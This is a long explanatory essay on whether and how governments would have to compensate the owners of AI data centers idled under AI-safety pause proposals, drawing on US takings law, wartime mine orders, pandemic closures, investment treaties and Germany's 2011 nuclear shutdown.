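# Compensating the owners of AI computing capacity shut down by government order

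## What an idling order would take from the owners of AI compute

Some proposals to reduce AI risks would have governments switch off most of the world's large AI data centers for a year or two. Private companies own most of the computers in them. A shutdown order would stop the income from those computers, but many of the owners' expenses would continue. The owners and their lenders, their customers, or taxpayers in one or more countries would have to bear the loss.

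An idling order is a binding government order that machines stay switched off for a period while their owner keeps title to them. It would cover "compute", the usual word for the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models together with the buildings and power that serve those chips. No known law or treaty provides for idling AI data centers, so rules for paying the owners have to come from property law and from what states did when they closed nuclear reactors, coal plants, fishing fleets and, during the pandemic, shops and restaurants.

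### Three proposals and what they say about owners

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made the most drastic of these proposals in January 2025. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025), first published as "d/acc: one year later", argued for developing defensive technologies faster than dangerous ones. As a further safeguard, Buterin wanted a "soft pause button" on hardware that could cut the world's usable computing power by roughly 90 to 99% for one or two years at a decisive moment, as quoted by Windows Central. He wanted this power held in reserve and set no date for its use. A 90% cut would leave a tenth of the world's compute running and a 99% cut would leave a hundredth, so the compute sold by owners who stayed open would be ten times scarcer under the larger cut.

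In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe mechanisms for a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training runs above a set amount of computation. Most of these mechanisms would leave a data center free to do other work. Offline licensing comes closer to an idling order. Each chip's firmware would count its operations against a fixed budget. Once the budget ran out, the chip would slow down severely or stop until a regulator or treaty body issued a new license. The regulator could refuse, and because the budget covers all computation, a refusal would keep the chip from serving existing customers as well as from training a new model. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate that a firmware version needs a year or less of further research.

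Their paper includes penalties for owners who disobey, such as fines and the seizure of illicit chips, but no payment for owners who comply. Public funding has only a minor place in it. They cite the US Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which used subsidies and penalties to make farmers grow less, as a model for limiting chip production, so any subsidy on that pattern would go to chipmakers. They also cite Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme of 2020, as an example of how conditional public funding can steer private firms, including at the data center level. Such funding is an incentive to cooperate, and a firm could receive it without having lost anything.

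The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft treaty articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). It also requires monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

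Most data centers could keep running existing models under this draft. Where inspectors cannot verify what the chips are doing, Article VII requires the owner to power the hardware off, and inspectors keep checking that it stays off. The article sets no end date. Scher and colleagues expect verification to require either permanent on-site inspectors or a shutdown until better monitoring technology matures, and they cite an estimate of two to five years for robust monitoring built into the chips. Failed inspections under their draft could therefore also lead to an idling order as long as the one Buterin had in mind.

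Owners would keep title to their chips. Large data centers may remain in place "under private ownership", Scher and colleagues write, while owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. The commentary foresees a worse outcome for owners in a country that persistently breaks the agreement, since gathering chips into known sites makes it easier for other states to "disable" them. A nearly identical commentary on If Anyone Builds It, the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about superintelligence, uses "destroy" instead, an important difference for owners who hope to restart their chips one day.

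None of the fifteen articles requires anyone to compensate owners. Article III funds the coalition's regular budget from contributions by Executive Council members, at first the United States and China, and creates no fund for private losses. Only the supporting text mentions payment, in two places. A note on legal precedent suggests that the United States might gather its chips under the Takings Clause of its Constitution, which lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays. An appendix describes optional "storage and compensation programs", in which governments could buy chips outright, offer cheap electricity to owners who house their chips in monitored sites, or buy broken chips at a discount so that nobody repairs them.

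These programs are a tool for finding chips. Scher and colleagues rate them very useful for a state rounding up clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents on its own territory and somewhat useful at 1,000. They give no rating at 10,000 or above, where satellites and sales records are enough to find the chips. They also report that the vast majority of AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so the appendix offers least to the owners with the most at stake. This is more an omission than a refusal, since the draft leaves domestic implementation to each state, does not forbid states to pay, and acknowledges in its introduction that the agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets". A government that adopted the text as it stands would still have to write the payment rules itself.

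### Four kinds of order

The MIRI draft describes four things a state might do to a data center, with very different consequences for the owner.

| Order | Example in the draft by Scher and colleagues | What the owner keeps | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting some uses | Limits on training runs, chip speed and the links between chips (Articles IV and VII) | Title, and income from permitted work | The extra income from banned work |
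| Idling | Power-off where inspectors cannot verify use (Article VII) | Title, building, grid connection | All income for the period, and some of the chips' useful life |
| Seizing | Surrender or seizure of hardware after a violation (Articles XI and XII) | Perhaps the building and grid connection | The chips and everything they would have earned |
| Closing permanently | Removal or permanent disabling of chips when a state leaves the agreement (Article XV) | Perhaps the building and grid connection | The chips' use for good, and most of their resale value |

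Restrictions on use, seizure, permanent closure and idling each call for a different sum. A restriction on use costs the owner the difference in value between the best banned use and the best permitted one, which may be small if customers will still pay to run older models. Seizure calls for the price of the whole asset, which the state then owns. Permanent closure destroys the asset's value without transferring it to anyone. Idling calls for compensation for the time the asset is out of use, which is closer to rent.

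In practice, limits on chip speed, idling orders and closures can overlap. If the regulator sets a speed limit low enough, a data center has nothing worth selling and is in effect idled. An idling order that lasts long enough becomes a closure. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could run for decades, and they put the life of an AI chip at "only a few years". Under an open-ended order, neither the owner nor the official who has to work out the payment can tell whether the data center has been idled or closed.

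Fault also complicates compensation. Seizure in the MIRI draft is a response to a violation, and few people would want to compensate a company for chips it used in a forbidden training run. Article XV is a harder case because private owners who broke no rule lose their machines when a government decides to leave the agreement.

### What stops, what continues and what survives

When a site is shut down, its owner no longer pays avoidable costs, mainly the electricity that the machines would have used. The owner must still pay standing costs, including interest, rent, fixed grid charges, security and the core staff needed for a restart.

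Let R be the revenue that the site would have earned over the period, A its avoidable costs and S its standing costs. The owner makes R − A − S when the site runs normally and −S when it is idle, so the order costs the owner R − A. This is the owner's lost profit, meaning the missing revenue less the costs that the order let the owner avoid. Suppose a site has revenue of 100, avoidable costs of 15 and standing costs of 60. It makes 25 in a normal year and loses 60 in an idle one. A payment of 60 would keep the owner solvent but leave no profit, while a payment of 85 would also restore the 25 that the owner would have made. Much of the disagreement over compensation is about whether the state should pay the standing costs or the lost profit.

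AI chips lose value quickly even when they are switched off, a difficulty that a closed restaurant does not have. If, for example, a chip has a useful life of four years and a building has one of twenty, a two-year order uses up half of the chip's earning time and a tenth of the building's. Idle chips avoid some wear, but they still become outdated as newer designs come out.

How quickly idle chips become outdated depends on the rest of the policy. The MIRI draft also bans research into better AI chips and allows a cap on their production, so an owner who restarted after two years would face fairly weak competition. If a pause didn't restrict chip design, the same owner could have to compete with many faster machines.

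Lost income and lost chip life also overlap. A chip is worth what it will earn, so a state that has paid for two years of lost profit has already paid for two years of the chip's life. An owner who claimed both would be claiming the same loss twice. If the idle years only postpone the chip's retirement, even full lost profit alone is too much, because the owner will earn part of that income later.

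The owner would still keep title to the chips, a building with most of its useful life left, and a grid connection. But title would be worth less than before, because under the MIRI draft every transfer of chips would need approval, which would be easily given for buyers inside the coalition and normally refused for buyers outside it. Filling the spare floor space with ordinary servers might not be simple either, because the draft calls for states to keep AI chips and unrelated computers in separate facilities.

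### The American directive of June 2026

The US government has already interrupted an AI company's business by order, though that order restricted access to models and did not shut down computing hardware. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country and including its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), which called the order unprecedented.

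The government relaxed the controls in steps. A letter of 26 June let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models and that access would begin to return the next day (quoted in Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The controls had lasted eighteen days.

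This was a restriction on use, the mildest of the four kinds of order. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the directive did not stop the company from running them on the chips that had served Fable 5. Its loss was what customers would have paid for the two new models beyond what they kept paying for the old ones. Even that loss would be awkward to claim. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. The government could reply to a claim that it had barred only foreign nationals and that the company had chosen to cut off everyone else. Anthropic could answer that it had no other way to comply at a few hours' notice.

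Anthropic neither requested payment nor estimated its loss in its statement of 12 June. It objected to the evidence and the procedure, but accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair statutory process. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same weeks OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A firm that agrees to a request has a weaker claim than one that obeys an order. The company pauses of autumn 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models, as it described that November in "Managing frontier AI risk", and Anthropic delayed its next model, as its chief executive Dario Amodei announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2".

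### The decisions that a scheme would have to make

A government that wanted to idle machines would first have to decide whether it owed the owners anything or was paying to win their cooperation. It would have to define who counts as an owner, since one company may hold the building, another the chips and a third a contract to use them. It would also have to choose whether to cover standing costs or replace lost profit, and whether to fix the sum in advance or measure the loss afterwards. Standing costs fall due every month, so an owner could go bankrupt during a careful measurement that took years, but a government that paid quickly would need a way to recover any excess. Someone would have to fund the compensation, and the money might have to come from abroad if the country that hosts the machines is not the one that most wants them off. The government would also need to set a cut-off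 date after which newly built capacity earns no right to compensation, or companies might build data centers expecting a government to pay them to stand idle.

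## When the law requires the state to pay

To win compensation for an idling order in the United States, an owner has to show that the order was a taking. A taking occurs when the government acquires property or restricts its use so severely that the restriction amounts to an acquisition, and the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" in both cases. Seizing chips would easily qualify, but ordering an owner to keep them switched off in its own building might not. In the closest precedent, mine owners lost their claim for compensation over a wartime order that stopped most of the country's gold mining.

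### The American test

A court first asks whether the government has taken possession of the property or forced the owner to let other people occupy it. If so, the government ordinarily has to pay, even if the occupation is short and the public reason for it is good. The Supreme Court applied this rule to movable goods in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), which concerned raisins that growers had to set aside for the government, so the rule should cover AI chips too.

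If the government has not taken possession, the court asks whether its order removed all economically beneficial use of the property. Lawyers call this the "total wipeout rule" (Micah Musser, *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, 2026). The leading case is *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the state barred a developer from building houses on two beachfront lots.

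The owner of an idled data center would have trouble using this rule. In Lucas, the Supreme Court warned that owners of personal property, unlike landowners, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless. Judges disagree about whether this warning limits the rule to land. Musser describes a case in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. One judge in the majority applied the wipeout rule to trade secrets, while the other would have limited it to land. An owner could avoid this dispute by claiming for the whole site and not just the chips, but a building with a large power supply has other uses, so the loss would no longer be total.

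Courts therefore judge most claims under a looser test from Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City (1978). New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court held that the city owed nothing, since the owner could go on using the station as before. Courts now weigh how much value the owner lost, whether the regulation upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and the "character" of the government's action. Musser calls the meaning of this last factor "often mysterious", but an owner has a stronger claim if the regulation looks like a seizure.

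The first factor depends on what the court counts as the property. In CCA Associates v. United States (2011), federal law had kept the owner of an apartment building in a low-rent housing programme about five years longer than planned. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for money claims against the US government, compared the lost income with the value of the whole property over its remaining life. The loss was about 18%, which the court held was too little to require compensation.

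The same method would treat the owners of different parts of a data center differently. Suppose that chips make up 60% of a site's value and the building and grid connection make up the other 40%. A two-year order uses up half of the chips' life and a tenth of the life of the building and grid connection. If value runs out evenly over time, an owner of the whole site would lose about 34% of its value, while a company that owned only the chips would lose 50%. The chip company would have the better claim, though neither owner would be certain to win.

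An owner's expectations would depend largely on when it invested. A company that built a data center in 2020 had little reason to foresee an order to idle it. A company that buys chips after a government has announced that it may order a shutdown has a weaker claim, so publishing a cut-off date would help the government defend against claims in court and limit its spending on compensation.

### The coal mine and the gold mines

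Two Supreme Court cases arising from the Second World War show how much compensation depends on physical possession. In May 1943, to avert a national coal strike, President Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take over the mines and keep them running. The government held the Pewee Coal Company's mine until 12 October. According to *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), every mine had to fly the American flag and post placards reading "United States Property!", and the managers had to agree to act as the government's agents.

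The Court ruled for Pewee by five votes to four, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc. (1951)*. Pewee's mine had lost $36,128.96 during the seizure, but the company received only $2,241.26, about 6% of that. The lower court had attributed this part of the loss to government operation, mainly because of a wage increase. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that a government that runs a business has to bear its losses like any other proprietor, even if the owner would have lost more. He added that the usual compensation for temporary possession is the reasonable value of the property's use, which is close to a rent. Pewee had neither asked for that nor proved the amount.

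On 8 October 1942, seven months before the coal seizure, the War Production Board issued Limitation Order L-208. It gave operators of "nonessential" gold mines sixty days to stop all work except the minimum needed to maintain buildings and machinery and keep the tunnels safe. The Board, which directed American industry during the war, wanted to save equipment and hoped that the miners would move to copper and other scarce metals. It revoked the order on 30 June 1945, after almost 33 months.

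In United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co. (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a Court of Claims judgment in favour of six mining companies. Justice Harold Burton stressed that the government had not occupied, used or taken physical possession of the mines. It had made a reasoned decision about scarce resources in wartime, and the owners' losses were incidental to a lawful regulation. The companies argued that the order was irrational because its real purpose was to move workers. Burton answered that the Board could take labour into account, even though disappointingly few miners had moved to the other mines.

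Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, writing that no other wartime order had expressly forced a legitimate industry to close at such heavy expense. In his view, the government had obtained everything it wanted from the mines, which was "their complete immobilization" and the release of the miners. He thought it wrong to make compensation depend on "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag".

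Pewee recovered something because the government had taken over the operation of its mine, while the gold companies recovered nothing because the government had only told them to stop. An idling order would closely resemble L-208, since the owner would keep title and maintain the machines but be forbidden to run them. Some details match too. An amendment of November 1942 barred owners from selling certain machinery without permission, much as MIRI's draft treaty would require approval for chip transfers, and the Board exempted small mines.

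An owner's lawyer could point to some good differences from the gold mine case. The gold left in the ground in 1942 was still there in 1945, but a chip with a four-year life would lose more than two-thirds of that life in 33 months. The Court was also reluctant to compensate people for regulation during a total war, when almost everyone was bearing some loss. A peacetime idling order would fall on only one industry. Its whole purpose would also be to immobilize the machines, which fits Harlan's description even better than the gold mines did. The government's lawyer would reply that the machines, unlike the gold mines, were shut down because they were thought to be dangerous.

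The case also shows how long an owner might wait for a decision. In the 1940s the Senate passed a bill to give the mine owners relief from their creditors, but it died in a House committee. Congress reopened the period for suing in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against the companies thirteen years after the order ended. Three other companies had already lost in the Court of Claims because they could not show that they could have kept mining without the order. An AI company would likewise have to prove that it had the power, working chips and customers to earn the income it claimed.

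### Orders that end

The government may still have to pay when an idling order is temporary. In First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles (1987), a flood destroyed a church's camp and the county then banned building in the area. The Supreme Court held that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government must pay for the time the regulation was in force, even if the government later repeals it. The Court did not decide whether the county had taken anything, and a California court later held that it had not, partly because the ban protected people from floods.

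Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002) is less favourable to owners. The agency had stopped most building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it drew up a plan to protect the water. The landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land for that time and that this alone entitled them to compensation. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that land regains its value once a ban ends, so a court must consider the owner's whole interest, including the years after the ban, and apply the Penn Central factors. But it suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

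This reasoning suits land better than chips. A two-year order like the one Buterin proposed would leave the land and most of the building's useful life intact, but the chips would be outdated by the time they restarted. An open-ended order could outlast the chips' useful life, and their owner could then argue that the loss was permanent. No court has decided how Tahoe-Sierra applies to property that becomes outdated this fast.

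### No right to endanger the public

A government would probably defend an idling order by arguing that nobody owns a right to endanger the public, so an order that removes the danger takes nothing from the owner. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in Mugler v. Kansas (1887), in which a brewer lost most of the value of his brewery when the state banned beer. The Court held that a ban on uses harmful to health, morals or safety is not a taking.

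Lucas narrowed this defence for cases of total loss. The state avoids paying only if the use was already unlawful under established principles of property and nuisance law, for instance because the neighbours could have sued to stop it. A legislature's declaration that the use is harmful is not enough. Justice Antonin Scalia gave an example that would help a government worried about AI. If a nuclear plant turns out to stand on an earthquake fault, the state can order its removal without paying, because the owner never had a right to run a reactor there, even if nobody knew about the fault when the plant was built.

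An AI data center fits this example only in part. If scientists showed that running certain models could kill large numbers of people, their owners could hardly claim a property right to run them. But most of the machines covered by a broad order would be doing ordinary work such as answering customers' questions. Under the MIRI draft's power-off rule, an owner could lose the use of harmless machines because nobody can tell them apart from dangerous ones. That may be a sensible reason for a shutdown, but it does little to show that the owner had no right to run the machines. A government that had encouraged the construction of these data centers with tax breaks would find it even harder to argue that the owner had no such right.

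The size of the risk also matters. Reason's *Covid Beach Closures, the Takings Clause, and the Police Power Exception* (2025) points out that it is unclear "how great a threat to health or safety there must be" before the exception applies. Almost any use of property carries some small risk, so a low threshold would leave owners with little protection. Experts also disagree much more about the risk from AI than about the risk from a reactor on a fault line, and a judge would have to decide how much of that disagreement to let the legislature resolve.

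### What happened to businesses closed in the pandemic

Courts had to apply these rules to many healthy businesses in 2020, when governments closed restaurants, gyms and bars to slow the spread of COVID-19. In the United States, the owners mostly lost their takings claims. *Economic Liberty Takings*, an article in a George Mason University law review, describes two of these cases. In Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf (2020), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that closing businesses that were not "life-sustaining" was not a taking. In McCarthy v. Cuomo, a New York case, the owner of a strip club could not show a total loss because the club could still sell takeaway food and drink. A court might similarly find that a data center owner has not suffered a total loss if the owner can still rent out the floor space.

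A California appeals court reached the same result in 640 Tenth, LP v. Newsom. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the court held that a "mandated-but-temporary business closure to deal with a public health emergency" requires no compensation. About half a dozen federal trial courts in the state had already ruled the same way.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice came to a similar conclusion in March 2022, for different reasons. The owner of a hotel and restaurant in Brandenburg, closed for about six weeks in the spring of 2020, sued for lost earnings and uncovered running costs. German infection law compensates people whom the authorities isolate as suspected carriers, but the court refused to extend it to healthy businesses that had to close as a general precaution. It also refused to apply the judge-made rule that compensates an owner for an unusual sacrifice caused by lawful state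 action. In the court's view, parliament should decide on relief for losses on this scale and how to distribute it. German owners can still rely on the constitution's protection of property, as nuclear plant operators did when the country phased out nuclear power.

The reasoning matters for compute because judges seem more willing to deny compensation when losses are widespread and short-lived. An idling order could last fifteen times as long as the Brandenburg hotel's closure and would affect far fewer owners. German law is more open to claims from people who bear a special burden for everyone else's benefit. Because there are so few owners of compute, they would find that easier to argue than millions of shopkeepers did.

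More recent American appeals have gone better for owners. The most striking is the Eleventh Circuit's *Lionel Alford v. Walton County* (2025), about an ordinance that closed every beach in a Florida county, including private ones, for four weeks in April 2020. Officers drove across the owners' beaches, parked at the entrances and threatened to arrest owners who stayed on their own sand. The trial judge had treated the ordinance as a restriction on use. The appeals court called it "a textbook physical taking", held that there is "no COVID exception" to the Takings Clause, and sent the case back for the trial judge to set compensation. *Another look sought in COVID-19 beach fight* (Vasquez, 2025) reports that the county asked the full court in December to reconsider.

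Alford would help a data center owner most if officials locked the server halls and kept the owner out, because the order would then look much more like the beach closure. An owner whose only duty was to keep the chips off could still go inside, as the owners of closed restaurants could. The permanent on-site inspectors that Scher and colleagues describe are a less certain case. The Supreme Court held in Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021) that forcing an owner to admit outsiders can be a physical taking even if they come only part of the time, but it made exceptions for some traditional government inspections. Officials would be less likely to face a claim if they cut the power remotely than if they occupied the building.

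In the same month, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused compensation to the owner of a print shop that police had wrecked while pursuing an armed suspect (Pena v. City of Los Angeles). Berger (2025), in *There is no COVID exception to the takings clause*, sees a split between the two courts and expects that the Supreme Court will have to settle it. The Eleventh Circuit requires payment even in an emergency, while the Ninth relies on a long history of public-safety action without payment. Until the Supreme Court rules, compensation for an idled data center could depend partly on whether it is in Florida or California, at least if a state or county gave the order.

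A claim over a federal order would go to the Federal Circuit instead. In Darby v. United States (2024), that court considered a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention order that halted most evictions for nearly a year. The Supreme Court had already found that the agency probably lacked the power to issue it, and the government argued that an unauthorized act cannot be a taking. Jenner & Block's *Federal Circuit Issues Important Takings Decision on Eviction Moratorium* reports that the court rejected that argument by two to one and let the landlords' claim proceed. The court declined to rehear the case in June 2025, according to Duane Morris' *Landlords Can Pursue Takings Claims Against US Government*. The landlords argued that they had lost physical control because tenants stayed in their buildings, and an idled data center has no such occupants. But under the ruling, if a president idled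 machines under a doubtful reading of an old emergency law, a court could find the order unlawful and the government could still owe the owners compensation for the months it was in force.

Some owners have won rulings without relying on the Takings Clause. North Carolina's constitution protects people's enjoyment of "the fruits of their own labor", and bar owners used this clause to challenge rules that kept them closed while restaurants reopened. The North Carolina Supreme Court let such claims continue in *N.C. Bar and Tavern Ass'n v. Stein* (2025), writing that constitutional guarantees "cannot be suspended in this state by executive fiat". The state may eventually have to pay, according to the Associated Press' *North Carolina Supreme Court says bar owners' COVID-19 lawsuits can continue* (2025). The bars complained of unequal treatment, and data center owners might have a similar complaint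 if an order idled AI chips but let a neighbouring cryptocurrency mine keep running.

### The Hill County lawsuit

Developers have already begun to bring takings claims over data centers, although these concern construction rather than shutdowns. On 12 May 2026 the commissioners of Hill County in rural Texas voted three to two for a moratorium of up to a year on new data centers. A developer, RCM Hill, sued fifteen days later. According to its *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), the company had spent more than sixteen months and nearly $1 million preparing a 1,235-megawatt data center, and had contracts to buy more than 800 acres for over $80 million. The complaint put the county's potential liability at more than $100 million.

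RCM Hill had spent $1 million, far less than the $100 million in its complaint. It had agreed to pay about $100,000 an acre for land, most of which the county valued at $7,100 an acre as farmland. Across 800 acres, the difference is about $74 million. But the company had not yet bought the land, so much of its claim was for a loss it would suffer only if it had to complete the purchases, or for the value of a project that did not exist yet. The delay also threatened its place in the queue for a grid connection, which required a $61.75 million deposit by late July.

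RCM Hill argued that the moratorium was a total wipeout or, failing that, a taking under Penn Central. *Machines Fight Back* (The National Law Review, 2026) suggests that the company's strongest argument might instead be that Texas counties have no power to impose such a ban at all. This is easier to argue because, according to the complaint, the county's chief official, Judge Shane Brassell, said "it's illegal" at the hearing before voting for the moratorium.

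On 4 June, the county replaced the moratorium with a checklist for developers (Goldenstein, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*, 2026). Its leaders wanted to protect taxpayers from a possible judgment (Texas Public Radio, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, 2026). RCM Hill then withdrew its suit in return for $100,000 towards its legal fees (KXXV, *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U-turn by Hill County*). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether a data center moratorium can be a taking. A weak claim for a very large sum was enough to make a small county drop its moratorium eight days after the developer sued, though the county's doubtful legal authority must have helped. A national government would face many more $100 million lawsuits, though it has much less reason to fear each one.

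Other developers are suing on different grounds. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a North Carolina company that says it spent more than $11 million on a 750-megawatt project after the county confirmed in a zoning permit that the project was allowed. The company claims the permit gave it a vested right, which a later change in the rules cannot remove. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered a one-year pause in certain environmental permits for new data centers that would draw more than 50 megawatts. Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development* cautions that temporary development bans are not automatically takings, but calling a ban temporary does not protect it from a claim either.

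All of these orders block future buildings. The owner of a data center that is already running has spent the money, holds the permits and can show actual revenue, so the same arguments would be stronger against an order to idle it.

### Writing a payment procedure into the law

A legislature can provide for compensation before any court decides whether it is owed, and Musser recommends that AI laws include their own procedure for claims. Musser relies on two trade-secret cases. In the tobacco case, the appeals court struck down the entire Massachusetts statute, which gave the companies no way to seek compensation. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court accepted a federal pesticide law that sent disputes about the value of companies' data to arbitration first. Musser concludes that such a procedure makes a court less likely to strike down the law or second-guess the sum an arbitrator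 sets.

Musser writes about laws that force AI companies to reveal information, and presents the advice as a way to manage risk, not as a prediction. In December 2025, the AI company xAI sued California over one such law, which requires it to publish information about its training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any trade secret.

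The advice also applies to idling orders, with one adjustment for federal ones. Owners can normally sue the federal government for compensation even when the statute doesn't provide for it, and as long as they can, courts will not usually stop a federal programme because it may be a taking. The risk that a judge would strike down the whole law is therefore greater for a state than for Congress. For a federal order, a built-in procedure would mainly save time. With one, the gold mine owners could have had an arbitrator's answer in 1943.

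According to WilmerHale, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill in March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House in June. WilmerHale's account mentions no payment to developers. The bill would not shut down existing machines, so it would produce claims like RCM Hill's.

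The other main proposals of 2026 are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, all described in "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026). Each would let the government block dangerous models, a restriction on use that would leave owners free to run other software on the same chips. If Congress extended any of them to cover idling without adding a payment clause, owners' claims to compensation would depend on the Takings Clause and the precedent of the gold mines.

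### Foreign owners and investment treaties

A foreign owner may also be able to claim compensation under an investment treaty. Many countries have signed treaties in which they agree to compensate each other's investors for expropriation, whether it is direct or results from measures with a similar effect. Most of these treaties also require "fair and equitable treatment", which arbitrators have often read as protecting expectations that the state itself created. The investor can usually take a claim to international arbitrators without first going through the national courts, a right that domestic companies do not have.

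In December 2019, for example, the Netherlands passed a law that forbids burning coal to generate electricity, from 2030 for the newest plants. Two German energy companies, RWE and Uniper, had each opened a large coal plant there a few years earlier. The law gave them about ten years to convert or close the plants but no compensation. In 2021 both brought arbitration claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investment in energy. RWE sought about €1.4 billion and Uniper around €1 billion.

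They also sued in the Dutch courts, and in November 2022 the District Court of The Hague rejected their claims. The court accepted that the ban interfered with their property, but found that the companies should have foreseen tighter limits on coal when they decided to build. It also found that the transition period gave them time to adapt and recover some of their investment.

The arbitration claims never reached a decision on the merits. Uniper agreed to drop its case in 2022 as a condition of its rescue by the German government. RWE withdrew after Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in July 2023 that EU law does not allow an investor from one member state to bring this kind of arbitration against another. Vattenfall, a utility owned by the Swedish state, had earlier brought a claim against Germany under the same treaty over the country's nuclear exit.

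An idling order would be harsher than the Dutch ban in at least one way, because it would give owners little or no time to adapt. The Energy Charter Treaty would be little help to most of them because it covers energy, not computing. A general investment treaty might apply, depending on the nationality of the company that holds the investment. Investors from outside the EU would not face the obstacle that stopped RWE, so the Asian parent company of a Dutch data center could have a claim that a German parent would lack.

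Lawyers are already advising data center investors on treaty protection. The National Law Review suggests that treaties may sometimes protect foreign investors better than domestic law does, and advises them to arrange their ownership to qualify before a dispute becomes foreseeable. Arbitrators tend to reject claims from companies that moved their ownership to another country only after trouble had started. Investors will lose this opportunity as governments discuss idling orders more openly, because disputes over those orders will become foreseeable.

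Governments negotiating an international pause could reduce this risk by agreeing that their investors will not bring treaty claims over it against the other participating governments. Investors from countries that stayed out could still sue. Cancelling the older treaties would not solve the problem quickly, because many continue to protect existing investments for ten years or more after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty does so for twenty years, which is several times the working life of an AI chip.

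## Measuring the loss afterwards: Germany's nuclear exit

Germany forced eight nuclear reactors to close in 2011 but did not agree on compensation with their owners until 2021. The country's four nuclear companies, RWE, E.ON, EnBW and Vattenfall, spent most of those ten years suing for compensation. They first had to obey a three-month shutdown order, which closely resembled an idling order, and then a law that closed the same reactors for good. The companies received €2.4 billion for the permanent exit, but no court awarded them anything for the temporary shutdown.

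### The three-month shutdown

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Within days, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government announced that Germany's seven oldest reactors would stop for three months while experts reviewed the safety of every plant. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already out of service. The owners still owned their reactors, had to keep them safe, and could hope to restart them in the summer.

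The government had no law written for this purpose. On 16 March the environment ministry asked the German states, which supervise nuclear plants, to use section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. This section lets a regulator temporarily stop a plant if its condition could endanger people or property through radiation. The German reactors had not changed since the week before, but the ministry argued that Fukushima gave grounds to suspect a danger.

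RWE sued the state of Hesse within weeks over the shutdown of its two reactors at Biblis. In February 2013 Hesse's higher administrative court ruled that the shutdown was unlawful, because the state had not given RWE a chance to respond before issuing the order and had not met the law's conditions for a shutdown. That December the Federal Administrative Court refused to let Hesse appeal. RWE then claimed about €235 million in damages, but the claim never led to a damages judgment.

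E.ON and EnBW had obeyed the order without challenging it. They later sought about €380 million and €260 million in damages, but regional courts in Hanover and Bonn dismissed the claims in 2016. In Germany, a lawsuit against an official order normally suspends it until the court decides, unless the authority has declared the order immediately enforceable. The judges found that the companies could have avoided their losses by suing at once, and German law denies damages to people who carelessly fail to do so.

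The owner of an idled data center would therefore be wise to sue immediately, even if it intends to cooperate. A government serious about a pause would probably make its order immediately enforceable, so that the owner could not restart the machines by suing. This would also weaken the argument that defeated E.ON and EnBW, because filing a suit would no longer be enough to avoid the loss.

None of the eight reactors restarted. On 6 August 2011, less than five months after the temporary order, a new law ended their authorization to produce electricity. Any payment calculated for a three-month pause would not have reflected the permanent closure.

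### What the constitution protected

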